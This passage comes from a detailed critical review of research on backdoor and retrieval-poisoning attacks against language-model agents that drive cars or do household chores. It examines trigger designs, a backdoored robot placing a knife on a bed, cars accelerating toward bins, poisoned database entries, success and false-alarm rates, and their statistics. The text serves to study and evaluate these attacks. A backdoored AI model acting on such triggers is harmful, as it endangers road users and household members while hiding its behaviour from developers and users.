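The program ends with a comment in which the model checks its plan. In a clean example, the comment is that the task has raised no alarm. The backdoored model instead writes that the plan included the kitchen and that visiting the kitchen requires an additional plan. It then adds commands to find a knife, pick it up and put it on the bed.

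The trigger is a chore that takes the robot into the kitchen. The task doesn't mention the kitchen, so the model works out whether the robot will go there as it writes the plan. The word "kitchen" alone can't be the trigger, because every prompt lists the rooms of the flat among the things the robot can use.

Using such a common object as the trigger makes the attack easy to set off but hard to control. The attacker doesn't have to place the object in the home or even know where it is, because the user's next request to wash up will set off the attack. But the attacker can't choose the moment, and someone would soon notice a trigger this common. A rarer object would give the attacker more control, but somebody would have to put it in the home.

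Jiao and colleagues write that the robot carries out the knife plan instead of its original one, but in the program they print it carries out both, putting the plate in the sink and then the knife on the bed. A user who checked only whether the chore was done would find nothing wrong.

The household test is also stricter than the street test, because VirtualHome executes the program. A model that wrote an alarming comment but failed to produce working commands would not count as a successful attack.

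### Success rates

Scenario triggers worked less consistently than word triggers, and the results varied widely between models.

| Model | Lane choice in HighwayEnv | Street scenes | Household chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95.1% | 78% | 85% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 74.2% | 86% | not tested |
| PaLM2 | 100% | 36% | not tested |

In their abstract, Jiao and colleagues claim success rates "exceeding 65%" and reaching up to 90%. But PaLM2's rate on the street scenes is 36%, and two of the lane-choice rates are above 90%. The claimed range may come from the averages across the three models, which are 66.7% for street scenes and 89.8% for lane choice, but they present it as the range of the attack's success. The main text gives an overall average of 78.2%, which is the mean of the six driving figures.

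PaLM2's low score is probably not due to chance. If the test used 50 scenes, 36% means 18 successes, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 50%. Jiao and colleagues don't explain why the backdoor worked every time in the same model on the motorway but so rarely on city streets. The test scenes may have been clean training scenes with a bin added. Fine-tuning would then have already trained the model to give a normal decision for nearly the same text, and in PaLM2 this may have had a stronger effect than the backdoor.

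An average is also a poor measure of the danger, because an attacker can test several models and publish one in which the backdoor works well. LLaMA2's 86% on street scenes is therefore more relevant to a user than PaLM2's 36%.

The household figure of 85% cannot come from three runs of the six kitchen chores in the original set, because the nearest possible results are 83% and 89%. Jiao and colleagues probably tested other kitchen chores, but they do not state how many.

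They attribute the gap between scenario and word triggers to abstract conditions being harder for a model to learn. This is probably part of the explanation, since the model has to recognise a bin in varying sentences rather than a fixed phrase. The near misses may also have lowered the attack's success rate, because they teach the model to act safely in very similar scenes.

The lane-choice results are the hardest to interpret because Jiao and colleagues do not say what the scenario trigger in HighwayEnv was. The descriptions they give for the word-trigger test contain little besides the car's lane and two times to collision, so it is unclear where an object would be mentioned. Their knowledge-injection example for the same simulator adds a red Mazda with its hazard lights on, and the scenario trigger may have been something similar.

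Judging by its introductory page, Jiao and colleagues' public code doesn't identify the trigger, because the HighwayEnv data and evaluation are listed as still to be added. Half of the six figures in the 78.2% average therefore concern an unknown trigger. Readers can't judge whether it was rare or something a car meets every day, or whether an attacker could arrange it.

### What a clean model would do in the same scene

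Some of the harmful actions counted in an attack success rate might have happened without the backdoor. Finding out how many requires a control test of a clean model on the same triggered scenes.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, showed how much difference this can make. They took text classifiers trained on clean data and gave them the triggered test sentences from several published attacks. They then defined the attack success rate difference as

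$$\text{ASRD} = \left|\text{ASR}(f_p, T_p) - \text{ASR}(f_c, T_p)\right|$$

where $f_p$ is the backdoored model, $f_c$ is the clean model and $T_p$ is the set of triggered inputs. The table shows their results for BERT, an early language model, when it had to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative.

| Trigger | Clean model gives the attacker's answer | Backdoored model gives it | Difference |
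|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 points |
| A particular sentence structure | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 points |
| A poetic style | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 points |

The backdoor accounts for only part of the poetic style's apparent effectiveness, which is close to that of the inserted words. The clean model also gives the attacker's answer to some of the rewritten sentences. In one hate speech test that used song lyrics as the style, the clean and backdoored models were less than 0.2 points apart. Shen and colleagues identified two reasons. Rewriting a sentence can make it so unusual that any model misclassifies it, and it can change the meaning so that the attacker's answer becomes correct.

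Their formula has a small flaw. It uses an absolute value, so a trigger that made the harmful answer less common would look like a success. A signed difference avoids this.

A scenario trigger resembles the style triggers because a bin in the road can change which action is correct. Jiao and colleagues tested clean models with their word trigger but report no comparable test for scenarios. A change in overall accuracy would be hard to interpret here, but a count of how often a clean model sped up would be clear. They already had the benignly fine-tuned models and the 50 descriptions needed for that count.

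The missing control matters less for the household robot than for the driving models. A clean robot would hardly ever put a knife on the bed while washing up, so the 85% is almost certainly due to the backdoor. The benign driving models made very few mistakes in ordinary lane choices, but they might make more in an unusual trigger scene. With only two lanes, every such mistake would count as a successful attack. The GPT-3.5 model with the scenario backdoor chose wrongly in 22% of scenes without the trigger.

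On city streets, a clean model would probably slow down for most bins in its lane. It might speed up past those at the roadside, especially if the description gave a low speed. If it sped up in a tenth of the test scenes, the backdoor would account for 68 of GPT-3.5's 78 points and 26 of PaLM2's 36, and the attack would still be dangerous.

The experiments by Ni and colleagues, which tested both sudden braking and sudden acceleration, have the same gap. They measured false activations on images without the trigger object, so the results do not show how a clean model reacts to that object. In one of their examples, a clean model slows down for a traffic cone. Some of the braking they count as successful attacks could therefore be ordinary caution, depending on how strictly they separated the two. Acceleration towards a person or obstacle is easier to attribute to the backdoor.

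### From a sentence about a bin to a real object

Jiao and colleagues present the scenario trigger as the more practical attack because someone can set it up physically. The street tests don't test that claim, because a language model added the bin to the text, so they don't show whether a scenario descriptor would mention a bin in the scene.

The descriptions of the CARLA training images can't show how often GPT-4 recognised the bin, because Jiao and colleagues told GPT-4 that there was always a grey bin in front of the car and that it should make one up if it could not see it. This kept the descriptions consistent. They don't report how many of the bins GPT-4 invented. The instruction suggests that GPT-4 sometimes missed the bin, although they may have added it only as a precaution.

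For a single decision, the chance of a successful physical attack depends on two probabilities:

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = P(\text{description reports the trigger}) \times P(\text{harmful action} \mid \text{trigger reported})$$

The tests measured how often the attack succeeded when the description mentioned the trigger object. A real descriptor might miss the grey bin at night, leave out its colour or call it a container. If it reported the grey bin half of the time, GPT-3.5's 78% success rate would fall to 39%.

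Some designs would block the trigger. DiLu's scenario descriptor reports lanes, positions and speeds in a standard form, so a grey bin could at most appear as an obstacle. A free-text description gives the decision module more information about unusual situations, but it also gives an attacker more possible triggers. Developers could limit these by including only details that matter for driving. For example, they could omit a bin's colour but would have to include its size and position.

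A moving car also makes many decisions in a row, so a backdoor that fails to trigger on one description may trigger on the next. Equally, the model might accelerate once and brake a moment later. In the hybrid systems that Ni and colleagues describe, the language model makes general decisions and a conventional planner turns them into precise control signals. Such a planner could block a decision to speed up towards an obstacle, but neither group tested an attack against a complete car with such a check.

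A physical attacker clearly gains something from the backdoor, unlike an attacker who can already edit the prompt. A car with a clean model would normally slow down or steer around a bin left in the road, but the same bin could make a car with a backdoored model speed up.

Ni and colleagues came closer to a physical test. Their models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, take images directly, so no written description could leave the object out. They used an image-editing model to add a trigger object to nuScenes photographs, then trained on each edited image alongside the original so that the model learned to connect the harmful answer with the object rather than with the surrounding street.

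Ni and colleagues tried five objects: a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose and a fire hydrant. On edited images, the rate at which LLaVA-1.5 chose sudden acceleration ranged from 57.8% for the hydrant to 89.5% for the balloon. MiniGPT-4's rates ranged from 60.7% to 78.7%. The researchers suggest that the backdoor usually worked better in LLaVA-1.5 because training could adjust its language model, whereas MiniGPT-4's stayed fixed. LLaVA-1.5's image encoder stayed fixed, so its backdoor lies in how the model interprets and responds to the encoded image. This makes it closer to BALD's text-based backdoor than the difference in input suggests.

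For the more realistic test, Ni and colleagues took photographs of real objects and found others online. The largest set had 100 pictures of people holding balloons, and LLaVA-1.5 chose to accelerate suddenly in 92% of them (95% interval about 85% to 96%). Although the model had learned the trigger from artificially inserted balloons, it also responded to real ones. The attack tended to fail in crowded scenes, including one with many bicycles.

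The evidence for the other objects is weaker. The cone and the football had only 25 photographs each, so each photograph counts for four percentage points. Some of the reported rates, such as 65%, are impossible with 25 photographs, so either the number of photographs or the rate must be wrong. The tests also used still images of real objects. No car approached a balloon, received a series of changing images or acted on the model's answer.

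Later papers widened the range of visible triggers. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections, and *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* combines graffiti with a trigger that works across languages. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses objects in view as triggers for robots and other embodied agents.

A trigger can also be something that happens over time. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses the paths of one or more other vehicles to trigger a backdoor in a system that learned to drive from recorded data. It specifies the vehicles' behaviour in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order. An attacker would then only need to drive near the victim in the specified way, without leaving anything in the road.

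## Knowledge injection: a trigger phrase in retrieved text

A model with a scenario trigger misbehaves only in the situation it was trained on. If the attacker trained it on grey bins, a parked van will not set off the backdoor. Knowledge injection removes this limit by splitting the trigger into a rare phrase and a specific situation. The attacker fine-tunes the model to misbehave when it reads the phrase, as with a word trigger, and then adds an entry to the database that the system searches before each decision. The entry contains the phrase and describes the situation. When the car or robot meets a similar situation, the system retrieves the entry and adds it to the prompt, and the phrase sets off the backdoor.

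### What the poisoned entry contains

In Jiao and colleagues' motorway example, the entry describes a red Mazda with its hazard lights on, directly ahead of the car. It gives a time to collision of 4.8 seconds in the left lane and 7.7 seconds in the right, compares the two and recommends the right lane. This is good advice, apart from the trigger phrase in the middle of the description.

Jiao and colleagues describe such entries as factually and logically correct. This one has a small error. The car is in the left lane in the description and in the right lane in the reasoning, but the recommended lane is still correct. Someone checking the database for false statements or dangerous advice would have no reason to remove the entry.

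A benignly fine-tuned model can use the entry safely. With retrieval switched on, the trigger phrase changed the accuracy of these models by at most 4 percentage points, or two of the 50 street scenes.

The backdoored model does not follow the entry's advice. In the printed training example, the current scene presents the same lane choice as the word-trigger example, but without the phrase or the Mazda. Although the retrieved worked example chooses the option with the longer time, the model gives the same false reasoning as in the word-trigger example and chooses the left lane.

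The street example shows even more clearly that only the phrase matters. The retrieved entry is about following another vehicle at night, and its decision is to slow down. The current scene is a well-lit suburban street with a right turn ahead. Yet the model's answer is that the phrase means it must accelerate whatever the situation.

Because the training ties the attack to the phrase alone, the attacker can choose the situation after publishing the model. Replacing the red Mazda with a delivery van takes one new database entry, whereas a new scenario trigger would take another round of fine-tuning. A developer who finds and deletes the entry stops the current attack, but the backdoor stays in the model and will respond to the next entry that contains the phrase.

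### How the system picks an entry

The system turns text into vectors with a model called Sentence-BERT. If $E(q)$ is the vector of the current scene and $E(k)$ is the vector of a database entry, their cosine similarity is

$$\text{sim}(q,k) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(k)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(k)\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so that only their directions count. Two vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1. The system calculates this for every entry in the database $D$ and retrieves the one with the highest score:

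$$k^* = \arg\max_{k\in D}\ \text{sim}(q,k)$$

Only the winner enters the prompt, so a poisoned entry that comes second has no effect.

A bin in the scene may not be enough to make a poisoned entry rank first, as a simplified example shows. Suppose each vector had only five numbers, which recorded whether the text mentioned a city street, rain, trees, heavy traffic and a bin. The current scene has everything except heavy traffic, so its vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 1). A clean entry about a rainy, tree-lined city street has the vector (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and a similarity of 0.87 to the scene. A poisoned entry about a bin on a dry city street with heavy traffic has the vector (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) and a similarity of only 0.58. The clean entry therefore ranks higher, even though it doesn't mention a bin.

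Real sentence vectors have hundreds of numbers without such neat meanings, but the same problem arises. A street description covers the road, weather, buildings and traffic, and only one sentence mentions the bin.

### Success rates

For knowledge injection to work, the system must retrieve the poisoned entry and the phrase must then set off the backdoor:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{harmful action} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

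On the street scenes, where the entries described a grey bin, the combined rate was 35.5% × 100% = 35.5%. On the motorway, where Jiao and colleagues used the red Mazda, they report only the combined rate.

| Model | Motorway, red Mazda, whole attack | Street scenes, grey bin, whole attack | Street scenes, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 35.5% | 100% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 96.8% | 35.5% | 100% |
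| PaLM2 | 95.2% | 35.5% | 100% |

All three models scored 35.5% in the street test, which is 11 of its 31 scenes. The scores are the same because Sentence-BERT picks the entry before the language model receives any input. The poisoned entry presumably reached each model in the same 11 scenes, and each model sped up in all of them.

With so few scenes, the true retrieval rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 53%. The 100% in the last column comes from 11 cases per model, so the true rate could be as low as 72%, although the near-perfect results for word triggers make a high rate likely.

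In the motorway tests, the attack succeeded every time against GPT-3.5, so the system must have retrieved the poisoned entry every time. If the other two models faced the same scenes and database, their prompts also always contained the trigger phrase, and the attack failed in 3.2% and 4.8% of cases because the phrase did not set off the backdoor.

On household chores, Jiao and colleagues report an attack success rate of 1.00. The backdoored robot completed 0.40 of its ordinary chores, the same share as the benign one. They give putting something in the fridge as an example of a household situation, but do not say how many of the test chores matched the poisoned entry or whether retrieval ever failed. The 1.00 may therefore cover only the second factor in the formula.

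Clean accuracy changed little for two of the three driving models. On the street scenes, GPT-3.5 with retrieval scored 66% with or without the backdoor, and LLaMA2-7B scored 74% without it and 80% with it. PaLM2 fell from 84% to 72%, a difference of six scenes. The drop could be chance, but a user who compared the scores might prefer the version without the backdoor.

The abstract's figure of nearly 100% success for knowledge injection excludes the retrieval failures on the street scenes. If those failures are counted, knowledge injection succeeded less often on GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-7B than a scenario trigger based on the same object, which succeeded 78% and 86% of the time, respectively. On PaLM2, the two attacks had about the same success rate. The tests used different descriptions, so the gap is approximate.

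Jiao and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs a specific, detailed situation to get the entry retrieved. This is plausible, but their comparison changes the length of the scene description as well as the level of detail. A sentence about a Mazda makes up much of a short motorway description and has a large effect on its vector, while a sentence about a bin is a small part of a long street description. They also do not say how many clean or poisoned entries the motorway database held. Testing the red Mazda in the street scenes would show how much of the improvement comes from the choice of situation.

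As with the grey bin, a descriptor that reports only positions and speeds would leave out the details that distinguish the rare car, so nothing would prompt the system to retrieve the poisoned entry.

### Poisoning a database without changing the model

An attacker who can write to the database might not need a backdoored model. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) attacked question-answering systems whose models had no backdoor. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and adds short texts to the database that support it. The model then answers from these texts when the system retrieves them.

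Each text has to be similar enough to the question to be retrieved and convincing enough to change the answer. These aims can conflict. On one set of questions, exact copies of the question filled all the retrieved places but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time, because they contained no false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore joined a copy of the question, for retrieval, to a false passage, for changing the answer. Knowledge injection also combines two pieces of text, but the second is a harmless-looking phrase that affects only the backdoored model.

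Zou and colleagues added five texts per question to databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. With PaLM2 as the language model, the attack succeeded on 91% to 99% of questions, depending on the database. Someone attacking a driving system could not copy this method exactly, because nobody knows in advance how the descriptor will word a scene.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, tested an attack on a driving system. Like Zou and colleagues, they left the language model unchanged. They added examples with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for a trigger phrase that moves any scene description containing it to a part of the vector space far from ordinary descriptions and close to others with the same phrase. The poisoned examples contain the phrase and lie in that region too, so the system retrieves them as the nearest entries.

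This works only if the phrase appears in the current input, so the attacker must both poison the database and write to the prompt during use, as with a word trigger.

| | Knowledge injection | PoisonedRAG | AgentPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker train the model? | Yes | No | No |
| What the poisoned entry contains | Correct advice and a trigger phrase | A false statement | A harmful example and a trigger phrase |
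| What brings up the entry | A similar situation | A particular question | The trigger phrase in the current input |
| Must the attacker write to the prompt? | No | No | Yes |

Chen and colleagues added 20 poisoned experiences to the driving system's memory of 23,000 past experiences. In tests with two language models and two types of retriever, all the retrieved examples were poisoned 78.0% to 84.4% of the time. When that happened, the model chose the harmful action in 64.9% to 94.7% of cases. The final harm, such as a collision, occurred in 54.7% to 59.6% of all tests. The abstract reports an average success rate of over 80%, which matches the retrieval figure. Across the three systems tested (driving, question answering and health records), the final harm occurred about 63% of the time on average.

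Even the figures for final harm may overstate what the attack caused. For comparison, Chen and colleagues adapted a method designed to make chat models answer harmful questions. In one driving experiment using this method, every retrieved example was poisoned in only 12.5% of runs, and the model chose the harmful action in 90.3% of those. That is about 11% of all runs, but the recorded rate of final harm was 42.5%. Some of the difference may come from runs in which only some of the retrieved examples were poisoned. The rest may be accidents that would have happened anyway, but the results don't include a rate of harm without an attack.

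With a backdoored model, an attacker can use a true database entry, so checking the entry's facts and recommendations will not expose the attack. A backdoor may also work where false examples fail, as those of *BadChain* mostly did against the fine-tuned driving models. Jiao and colleagues did not test the closest comparison, a clean driving model that retrieves an entry with a plainly wrong decision.

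The attacker still has to get the entry into the database. Zou and colleagues point out that anyone can edit Wikipedia, and Chen and colleagues consider memories hosted by an outside company. A car maker's collection of past drives is probably harder to reach than Wikipedia. But the developers of the driving system that Chen and colleagues attacked had published its 23,000 experiences, so other developers can download a memory as well as a model. Someone who takes both from the same unknown source risks giving one attacker control of both halves of the trigger.

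### What a larger database would change

The database for the street test held only 28 entries, three of them poisoned. If the system had picked entries at random, it would have chosen a poisoned one 10.7% of the time, or in about three of the 31 scenes. With the grey bin, it chose a poisoned entry in 11 scenes.

The test also made a poisoned entry easier to retrieve than it would be on a real street. The 31 test scenes and the three poisoned entries came from the same simulator and scene program, while the 25 clean entries came from recordings of real cities. The poisoned entries therefore probably shared more with the test scenes than the bin. The system still chose a clean entry in 20 of the 31 scenes.

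Every extra clean entry is another competitor. Suppose each one independently had the same chance of being closer to the current scene than the best poisoned entry. A chance of 4% would roughly reproduce the result, since

$$(1 - 0.04)^{25} \approx 36\%$$

With 100 clean entries, the same calculation gives less than 2%, and with 1,000 it gives practically zero.

The real decline would be slower because scenes differ, and a poisoned entry that describes almost exactly the current street may still rank above thousands of clean entries. However, a large collection of city drives would include some ordinary scenes with bins, and these would compete with the poisoned entries in the scenes the attacker is targeting. None of the 25 clean entries was chosen for its resemblance to the trigger.

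The attacker could add more poisoned entries, but would need more than 1,000 of them to keep the same proportion in a database of 10,000. That is hard to reconcile with the limited database access that Jiao and colleagues assume.

The health-records system that Chen and colleagues tested came with only four stored experiences, and almost every attack they tried on it succeeded. A database that small can be misleading, so they added 700 more experiences to make the test harder.

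Size alone does not protect a database, however. Zou and colleagues succeeded with five texts among millions by starting each text with an exact copy of the question. On the smallest of their three databases, leaving out the copy cut the success rate from 97% to 69%, and only about half of the retrieved texts were then poisoned. On another, with 5.2 million texts, the attack still succeeded every time with the false passages alone. With their optimised phrase, Chen and colleagues got even a single poisoned experience retrieved 62% of the time on average.

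The attack's success depends on how closely the poisoned entry matches the input compared with the closest other entry. If the trigger is a grey bin, a database of thousands of entries would probably reduce the success rate to well below 35.5%. A red Mazda with its hazard lights on might still work, at least where descriptions are short, because even a large database would contain few similar scenes. The attacker would then have to wait for such a car or supply one. A closely matching scene can also occur by chance, which would set off the attack without the attacker nearby.

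### Adding clean examples

A developer could try to dilute the poisoned entry by giving the model several clean examples alongside it. Jiao and colleagues tested this by starting with one retrieved example that contained the trigger phrase and adding more without it. With two clean examples, PaLM2 mostly made correct decisions again, but GPT-3.5 still followed the backdoor almost every time.

They write that GPT-3.5 still did so with ten clean examples, but their plot stops at four and they give no data for ten. The claim may well be true, since the plotted rate for GPT-3.5 hardly falls.

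Dilution can fail, probably because the added examples only show normal behaviour without the phrase, which the backdoored model has already learned. The poisoned entry does show a correct decision next to the phrase, but the model has learned to ignore that decision. If a model has tied the attack to the phrase appearing anywhere in the prompt, the added examples would therefore not change its answer. PaLM2 seems to have learned a weaker connection, which other text in the prompt could override.

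Clean texts counteract false statements more easily than they counteract a backdoor trigger. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved texts include more poisoned texts than texts with the correct answer. In the main PoisonedRAG experiments, Zou and colleagues added five poisoned texts per question to a system that retrieved five, so every retrieved text could be poisoned. With the backdoor in GPT-3.5, one entry containing the trigger was enough, even alongside four clean ones.

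In practice, the extra examples would usually come from retrieving more entries for each decision, which makes a poisoned entry more likely to reach the prompt. If the system retrieves five entries instead of one, a poisoned entry needs only to be among the five closest. The test did not measure this effect because it started with the poisoned entry already in the prompt. The clean examples retrieved with it may cancel the attack on a model like the backdoored PaLM2, but retrieving more entries would make the attack more likely to succeed on one like the backdoored GPT-3.5. A developer who does not know whether the model has a backdoor cannot tell which will happen. Adding a fixed set of trusted examples instead of retrieving more entries avoids this risk, but it would not have stopped the attack on GPT-3.5 either.

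### Is memory the weakest part of an agent?

*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on the planning, memory and tools of agents that answer questions, write code, use websites and drive. The memory attacks include PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison. BALD is not in the comparison.

According to the abstract, triggers persisted in 77.97% of memory attacks, 60.28% of tool attacks and 43.58% of planning attacks with GPT models. The same three numbers appear in the results as average attack success rates, although "persisted" sounds like a measure of how long a trigger stays in an agent's working text. These figures would not distinguish a trigger that stays in the prompt for many steps without causing harm from one that causes harm at once and disappears.

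Readers can recalculate the averages from the individual results for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini. The averages cover coding, question answering and driving but leave out websites, where all three memory attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-4o mini. The planning figure comes from *BadChain* alone, so it reflects that attack as much as planning in general.

In the driving tests, memory attacks also succeeded more often against these two GPT models, averaging about 89%, compared with 51% for *BadChain*. Against the five open models, *BadChain* succeeded 92% to 98% of the time, while the memory attacks ranged from 15% to 88%. A developer of a driving system therefore could not conclude from the headline figures that protecting the memory matters most.

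*BadChain* did badly against the fine-tuned models in the BALD experiments but worked far better in those of Feng and colleagues, who used newer models and did not fine-tune them on the driving task. Either difference could explain the gap, but the driving tasks also differed, so the cause remains unclear.

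## How often each trigger fires by accident

A backdoor can fire in three ways when no attacker is nearby. The model may react to a situation that resembles the trigger scenario, such as one with a blue bin instead of a grey one. It may react to part of a trigger phrase. Or the real trigger may occur by chance, and the model then does what the attacker trained it to do.

Accidental firings can harm a user whom nobody is attacking. They can also expose the attack, because someone who sees a car speed up towards a blue bin may stop using the model and warn others. Jiao and colleagues therefore list a low false alarm rate as one of the attacker's aims. This rate is the share of near misses that set off the backdoor, so it excludes firings caused by partial phrases or by real triggers that appear by chance.

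### A trigger that turns up every day

The kitchen trigger shows how much this can leave out. Suppose six in ten chores in a home involve the kitchen, as in the original test tasks, and the backdoor fires on 85% of those, as it did in the tests. It then fires on 0.6 × 0.85 = 51% of all chores, and the chance that it fires at least once in three chores is

$$1 - (1 - 0.51)^3 \approx 88\%$$

If the trigger is common in the home, the robot would probably leave a knife on the bed on the first day. Better training cannot prevent this, because the model is responding to the trigger as it was trained to. The attacker can make such accidents less frequent only by choosing a rarer trigger.

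A grey bin in the middle of a lane is much rarer than a visit to the kitchen, but grey bins at the kerb are common. In some of the street tests, the bin may have stood at the side of the road and still counted as the trigger. If the model also speeds up for those bins, a street on collection day contains dozens of triggers.

Jiao and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate for the household robot. The robot completed 67% of the chores outside the kitchen, but this doesn't rule out false alarms, because it can finish a chore and then move the knife.

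### Teaching the model where the trigger ends

If the training data contain only scenes with a grey bin and scenes without one, any rule that separates the two groups fits the examples. The model could therefore learn to speed up when anything stands in the road, whatever its colour and whether or not it is a bin.

Jiao and colleagues added the near misses to exclude such broad rules, and gave them a different reasoning template from the trigger scenes. In both templates, the model first names what it sees, such as a grey bin or a green mailbox, and then writes whether an invented traffic rule about grey bins applies. If the rule applies, the harmful reasoning follows. Otherwise, the model reasons normally.

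The templates split one difficult decision into two easier steps. Once the model has written that the rule does not apply, it is likely to continue with a normal argument. The templates probably also make the difference easier to learn, because the answers to a grey bin and a blue bin separate at one early point, just after the name of the object. Without the templates, the two answers can begin in much the same way and diverge slowly.

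Jiao and colleagues tested these measures on GPT-3.5 and the street scenes, adding them one at a time. The last column below is the attack success rate minus the false alarm rate, so a model that reacted the same way to grey bins and near misses would score about zero.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Attack success | False alarms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three measures | 66% | 94% | 96% | −2 points |
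| Rewritten reasoning | 60% | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| Rewritten reasoning and near misses | 54% | 18% | 10% | 8 points |
| Rewritten reasoning, near misses and templates | 64% | 78% | 12% | 66 points |

Without any of the measures, the model did not distinguish a grey bin from something similar. If each test had 50 scenes, as the list of data suggests, it sped up in 47 scenes with a grey bin and 48 with something similar. Its accuracy on clean scenes was no lower than the final version's, so a user who tested it only on those would not have noticed the problem.

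Having a language model rewrite the reasoning for each scene cut false alarms to 72%. Ni and colleagues saw a far larger drop from rewriting, but they tested images without the trigger object, and recognising that the object is absent is easier than telling it from a lookalike.

Adding near misses cut false alarms to 10%, but attack success fell sharply, to 18%. The gap between the two rates stayed at 8 points, so the near misses had made the backdoor less likely to fire for any such object without helping the model to distinguish the grey bin. That gap, nine scenes against five, could be chance.

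With the templates, attack success returned to 78% while false alarms rose only to 12%. This is the first row with good evidence that the model could recognise its trigger. Clean accuracy also recovered from 54% to 64%, but that is a difference of only five scenes and could be due to chance.

Jiao and colleagues added the measures in only one order, so the table doesn't show whether the templates would work without the near misses or the rewriting. Each row also seems to come from a single trained model, and in other backdoor experiments, runs that differed only in their random initialization have produced very different results. Such variation probably doesn't explain a rise as large as 18% to 78%, but it may explain the smaller changes.

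A higher share of trigger scenes relative to near misses raised the attack success rate but made the backdoor less stealthy. An attacker can therefore make the backdoor miss its trigger less often by accepting more accidental firings, or the reverse.

### False alarm rates by model

The table gives the false alarm rates of the three driving models with all the measures in place. It also shows how often each model chose the wrong lane in scenes with neither the trigger nor a near miss.

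| Model | False alarms, lane choice in HighwayEnv | Wrong lane in ordinary scenes, backdoored (benign) | False alarms, street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.1% | 22.0% (0%) | 12% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 22.6% | 6.5% (0%) | 16% |
| PaLM2 | 42.0% | 19.4% (0.8%) | 2% |

PaLM2's results show the trade-off between missed triggers and accidental firing most clearly. On the lane choice, its backdoor fired on every trigger but also on 42% of near misses. On the street scenes, it fired on only 36% of triggers and 2% of near misses. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and the triggers probably did too.

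The 13.1% false-alarm rate for lane choice may include some ordinary errors, because any wrong choice in a near miss counts as a false alarm on this task. The middle column shows that GPT-3.5 chose the wrong lane more often in ordinary scenes than in near misses.

Some of those errors in ordinary scenes may also be the backdoor firing. After benign fine-tuning, the same models made almost no mistakes on this task, so the scenario backdoor or the training that planted it must have caused most of the errors. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoor occasionally fires in normal situations. Such accidental firing could matter more than the near misses, since ordinary scenes make up nearly all driving. Reading the reasoning behind each wrong choice would show how many the backdoor caused.

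The street figures are easier to interpret because a model can make a mistake there without speeding up. But a clean model might also speed up in some of these scenes, for instance past a roadside mailbox, and there is no count of how often it does.

### How uncertain is 12%?

On the street scenes, GPT-3.5's 12% corresponds to 6 false alarms in 50 near misses. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates that fit such a result:

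$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of scenes, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.12$ and $n = 50$, the interval for how often the backdoor fires on near misses is about 6% to 24%.

LLaMA2-7B's eight false alarms are consistent with a true rate of about 8% to 29%, so the test cannot show which of these two models is more precise. PaLM2's single false alarm is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%, and even the difference between one false alarm and six could be due to chance.

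The lane-choice test appears to have used about 60 scenes, since 8 out of 61 gives the reported 13.1%. With that many scenes, PaLM2's 42% would have an uncertainty range of roughly 30% to 54%, so its backdoor probably did fire by accident more often than GPT-3.5's.

These ranges account only for chance in which scenes were tested, not for the choice of near misses, which could matter more. A green mailbox differs from a grey bin in both colour and shape, whereas a silver bin or a grey crate is much closer. A test with more silver bins and fewer mailboxes would probably give a higher false alarm rate. A language model wrote the near misses for both training and testing, so the test may contain mostly the kinds of lookalike that the backdoored model had already learned to ignore.

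### From near misses to kilometres

A false alarm rate of 12% does not mean that the car speeds up by mistake on 12% of its journeys, or once in any particular distance. That depends on how often the car meets something that can set off the backdoor. With no attacker nearby, the expected number of accidental firings over 1,000 km is

$$Nf + Ta + Me$$

where $N$ is the number of near misses the car meets and $f$ is the false alarm rate, $T$ is the number of real triggers that appear by chance and $a$ is the attack success rate, and $M$ is the number of decisions in ordinary scenes and $e$ is the chance that the backdoor fires in one of them.

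Nobody has measured $N$, $T$ or $e$ for these models, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a car meets ten near misses and one grey bin in every 1,000 km, and the backdoor never fires in ordinary scenes. With GPT-3.5's rates on the street scenes, the result is

$$10 \times 0.12 + 1 \times 0.78 \approx 2$$

or about one accidental firing every 500 km. If both kinds of object were a hundred times rarer, the same model would fire by accident about once in 50,000 km. The false alarm rate is 12% in both cases, but an owner might notice the first model within weeks and the second only after years. A company with a thousand cars would see the problem much sooner than a private owner.

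In the first example, the real bin accounts for 0.78 of the two firings, although it is ten times rarer than the near misses. Even with no false alarms, the backdoor would therefore still fire about once every 1,300 km.

The last term can easily outweigh the others. At an average of 50 km/h, 1,000 km takes 20 hours, during which a module that decides once a second makes 72,000 decisions. If the backdoor fired on one ordinary decision in 10,000, it would fire about seven times over that distance, but a test with 50 clean scenes would almost certainly not trigger it.

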